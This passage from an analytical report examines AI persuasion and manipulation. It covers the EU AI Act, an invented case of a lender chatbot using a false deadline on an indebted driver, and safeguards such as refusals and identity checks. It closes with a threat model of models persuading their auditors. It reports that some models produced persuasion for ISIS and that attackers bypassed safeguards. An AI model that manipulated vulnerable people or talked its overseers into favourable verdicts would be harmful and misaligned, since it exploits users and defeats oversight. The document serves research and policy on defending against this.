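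The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require deception but, like the first ban, it does require a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Under the Act's introductory text, nobody has to prove intent to cause harm, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

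Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The concern is models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess manipulation under the European code, even though it no longer tracks that risk under its own framework.

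The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties underlying the code since 2 August 2026. But the code contains little about small models, and Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial showed that small models running on a researcher's own hardware can write effective fraudulent emails.

As Akbulut and colleagues point out, both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A model that used manipulative techniques on every user without success would not break either Article 5 ban unless significant harm was reasonably likely.

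### A loan offer built on someone's posts

In an invented case, a delivery driver posts publicly that his van has failed its inspection and that he is late with the rent. A lender's chatbot reads the posts and writes to him: "Every day off the road costs you money. I can get you €4,000 today, but this rate ends at midnight." The rate doesn't end at midnight. He borrows the money at 29% over two years and has to repay about €222 a month, when he has about €150 a month to spare.

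| What the first ban requires | Evidence a regulator might use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | The false deadline in the transcript | Fairly low |
| An appreciably impaired ability to decide | The rush, the appeal to fear, how clearly the chatbot showed the terms | High |
| A decision he would not otherwise have taken | His earlier plans, results from other customers | Very high |
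| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Missed payments, default rates among similar borrowers | Moderate |

The false deadline is the easy part for a regulator to address, provided it can get the transcript. Using his posts is not in itself a manipulative technique. If the chatbot had mentioned the van, given the true terms and left him a week to think, it would have been personalising an honest offer, even if he didn't welcome it.

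The lender will argue that the interest rate and monthly payment were on the screen when the borrower accepted. The legal question is whether the chatbot damaged his ability to use that information, and researchers have no agreed test for that. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, raters could barely agree on which borderline messages were manipulative.

Showing that he would otherwise have refused is even harder, because he needed money for the van before the chatbot wrote to him. Experiments can only estimate average effects, and the estimate depends on what the manipulative model is compared with. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments, 49% of people strengthened their preference after talking with a model told to manipulate, 42% after talking with one told not to deceive, and 17% after reading cards. If the manipulative model never deterred anyone who would have strengthened their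 preference anyway, about 65% of those who did so after talking with it did so because they talked to it instead of reading cards ((49 − 17) / 49), but only about 14% did so because of its manipulative instructions ((49 − 42) / 49).

A court asking whether manipulation more likely than not caused the decision would reach opposite answers depending on which of these two figures it used. The second comparison, which favours the lender, is closer to the Act's test because an honest sales chat is legal.

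Harm is a little easier to prove because the Act accepts harm that is reasonably likely. The regulator can act before the driver loses his home by pointing to what happened to earlier customers with the same budget. The Act is weaker on small losses. If the chatbot talked 50,000 people into paying €40 too much each, the total would be €2 million, but the lender could argue that nobody suffered significant harm.

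The ban on exploiting vulnerability looks like a better fit. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, so the regulator could leave the midnight deadline out of its case. But the driver's trouble must count as a "specific social or economic situation", which is clearer for someone in lasting poverty than for someone having a bad month. The ban doesn't list loneliness or anxiety, although a persuader could find both in a person's posts. The regulator would also want the lender's records as evidence that the chatbot picked out the driver's money problems and used them.

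Older laws may do more for the driver than the AI Act. European consumer law already bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire to rush a customer, and a regulator doesn't have to prove harm. Under EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026, a lender must check that a borrower is likely to be able to repay, and may not use data from social networks in that check. A regulator could therefore act against this loan without proving anything about the driver's state of mind. The AI Act matters more where no such rule exists, for instance when a companion chatbot persuades a lonely user to cut off their family.

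### Labels, refusals and fact-checking

Google's argument for moderate security rests on the assumption that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. The most popular defence is to tell people when they are reading AI-written text or talking to an AI, and the EU's AI Act requires this for many chatbots.

AI labels don't seem to make people harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. The conspiracy and election experiments are consistent with this, since participants changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Labels may still be worth having because people want to know, and because they make it harder for one operator to pose as many citizens. But an AI label doesn't reveal what the speaker is after. A borrower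 would learn more from "this assistant earns a commission on your loan" than from "this assistant is an AI", though half of Tang and colleagues' users failed to notice advertisements even when they were labelled.

Refusals stop persuasion before it starts, an advantage over every safeguard that relies on the target. But models have refused inconsistently. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether leading models would try to persuade someone of harmful things when a user simply asked, and many did. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathetic and coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS. FAR.AI also found that attackers could bypass the safeguards of models that had them.

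In the August 2025 results, four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to persuade on nearly every controversial or conspiratorial topic, and less often on plainly harmful ones. A later retest, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. This suggests that developers can train models to refuse, but that refusal can weaken again between versions. Google therefore has good reason to publish refusal tests for manipulation even while its models stay below the capability threshold.

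A refusal also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. "Persuade this man to join ISIS" is obviously harmful, but "Write a friendly note to Dr Weber about her conference talk" could come from a colleague or a fraudster. Most of the persuasion experiments concerned legitimate subjects, such as railways and charities, where refusals would hinder ordinary users. Nobody can rely on refusals from a freely downloadable model, because its users can retrain it to stop refusing.

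Checking accuracy would help because targets hardly notice false claims, but it would make persuasion more honest without making it much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. If that estimate reflects cause and effect, deleting the six or seven false claims from one of their most persuasive conversations would take about 2 points off an effect of 15.9. The model could also replace them with true claims.

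That would still help the people being persuaded, who would at least end up with correct facts. But it wouldn't help the driver much, because the deadline was the only false thing the chatbot told him. He did lose money every day the van was off the road, and no fact-checker would object to a message that left out what he could afford.

### Personal data, phishing training and identity checks

Restricting access to public personal data should do little against political persuasion, where personal information adds less than half a point, but it could do more against spear phishing. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, completely hiding the university staff's information might have prevented up to 144 of the 330 clicks on personalised emails (44%).

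Universities can't hide that much, because students and colleagues need to find people. It's unclear whether hiding a little would help, since some of the most effective emails were based on the shortest profiles. Removing obvious details from someone's posts still leaves clues a model can use. Limits on public data don't affect a chatbot that gets its information from the user.

Phishing training has disappointing results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than those who didn't. The Braunschweig staff had a week's warning, and a tenth of them still clicked on the model's personalised emails.

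Even much better training would not protect an organisation from an attacker who needs only one victim. If it halved the click rate for personalised emails, at least one of 100 recipients would still almost certainly click. Defences that still work after someone clicks are more promising, such as login keys that don't work on a fake website, or a rule that a second person must confirm large payments by calling a number already on file. Training makes more sense for the few people who approve those payments, because each mistake they avoid matters.

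Platforms can also use identity checks to keep out automated persuaders, but existing checks have a mixed record. X suspended 21 of the 48 fake accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues created, but left the other 27 running. The Zurich team used its accounts to argue on Reddit for months.

Stricter identity checks would make it expensive to run thousands of fake personas, but they wouldn't stop persuaders who use their own names, such as a lender or a candidate's campaign. The Russian operation in Latin America had real employees who could have passed any check. Verification would also make things harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, including some abuse survivors, a group the Zurich accounts impersonated.

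### Keeping transcripts private

Researchers hold thousands of conversations labeled with how much each one changed its target's views. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts, but only the measurements they took from the rest. UK AI Security Institute policy forbids sharing the other transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train persuasive models.

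In the team's 2025 experiments, training a model to imitate successful conversations barely helped. Using a second model that had learned from the conversations' outcomes to choose between drafts helped much more. This suggests that the outcomes are the valuable part of the data, so it is reasonable to withhold transcripts marked with them.

Withholding the conversations from Hackenburg and colleagues' study only slows down people who can't collect their own data. A company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than any research team and can see what its users later buy. Withholding the data also prevents other scientists from rereading the conversations to look for manipulation, or checking most of the software's fact-checking. Giving approved researchers access on a secure computer, as medical researchers have with patient records, would make much of this checking possible.

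### Models that persuade their own auditors

All these safeguards are designed for cases where a person uses a model to influence somebody else. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a model with its own aims influences the people who are supposed to audit it.

People make the final decision on whether a model is safe to release, after reading its answers and asking it to explain its work. As models do more complicated work, auditors depend more on the model's own account of what it did. If the model has an aim that its developers would reject, and can argue better than any expert, it might talk the auditors into a favourable verdict, and the audit would fail to catch the kind of model it was meant to catch. A milder problem can arise without a hidden aim, because developers who train a model on human approval may reward convincing explanations over correct ones.

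Company thresholds don't directly address whether a model could persuade the people overseeing it. Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, and Akbulut and colleagues tested it on members of the public. A separate threshold covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight, which might include persuading an auditor. But a model that is good at avoiding notice won't necessarily be good at convincing someone who is already looking closely, so the two skills need separate tests.

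The persuasion experiments are only indirect evidence about auditors, because none of those described here tried to persuade a trained auditor. The experts in them did the persuading, and the targets were ordinary survey participants with no particular reason to be suspicious. The targets discussed policies on which reasonable people differ, whereas an auditor often deals with questions that have a right answer.

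Knowledge gives some protection, but perhaps not much. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points among those who knew more (the 75th). This compares members of the general public, so it provides little evidence about someone who has studied a system for years. The smaller lead also doesn't show how far the better-informed people moved.

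The quiz in Schoenegger and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* is closer to auditing, because the questions had right answers and participants earned money for getting them right. Accuracy fell from 70% for people working alone to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers. Participants grew warier with experience, which is encouraging, but they could compare Claude's answers with what they already knew. An auditor will have fewer chances to do that with a system nobody fully understands.

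A strong objection is that auditors don't have to decide in a quarter of an hour. They can sleep on the decision, look things up, run their own tests and ask colleagues, none of which the targets could easily do. Making the models write at human speed and length cut their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, and most of the remaining effect of a conversation disappears within months. A model has little opportunity to persuade an auditor who works from test results and never discusses the verdict with it.

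However, time helps less than it might seem. The slowed-down models still moved people by nearly 10 points. Waiting also helps only when a decision can be delayed, and companies under pressure to release a model don't have ten months.

Consulting colleagues works best if they form their views separately. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right and take a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If a persuasive model first lowers each person's chance to 55%, the majority is right only 57% of the time. If all three have read the same misleading explanation and make the same mistakes, voting adds nothing. At least one auditor should therefore reach a verdict before hearing the model's explanation.

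Some researchers want to help the auditors by having two persuasive models argue opposite sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that the judges couldn't read in full. Human judges gave the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and training the debaters to be more persuasive helped judges find the truth. In that experiment, one side always defended the right answer and tried to win, but two copies of a model with the same hidden aim would have no reason to expose each other.
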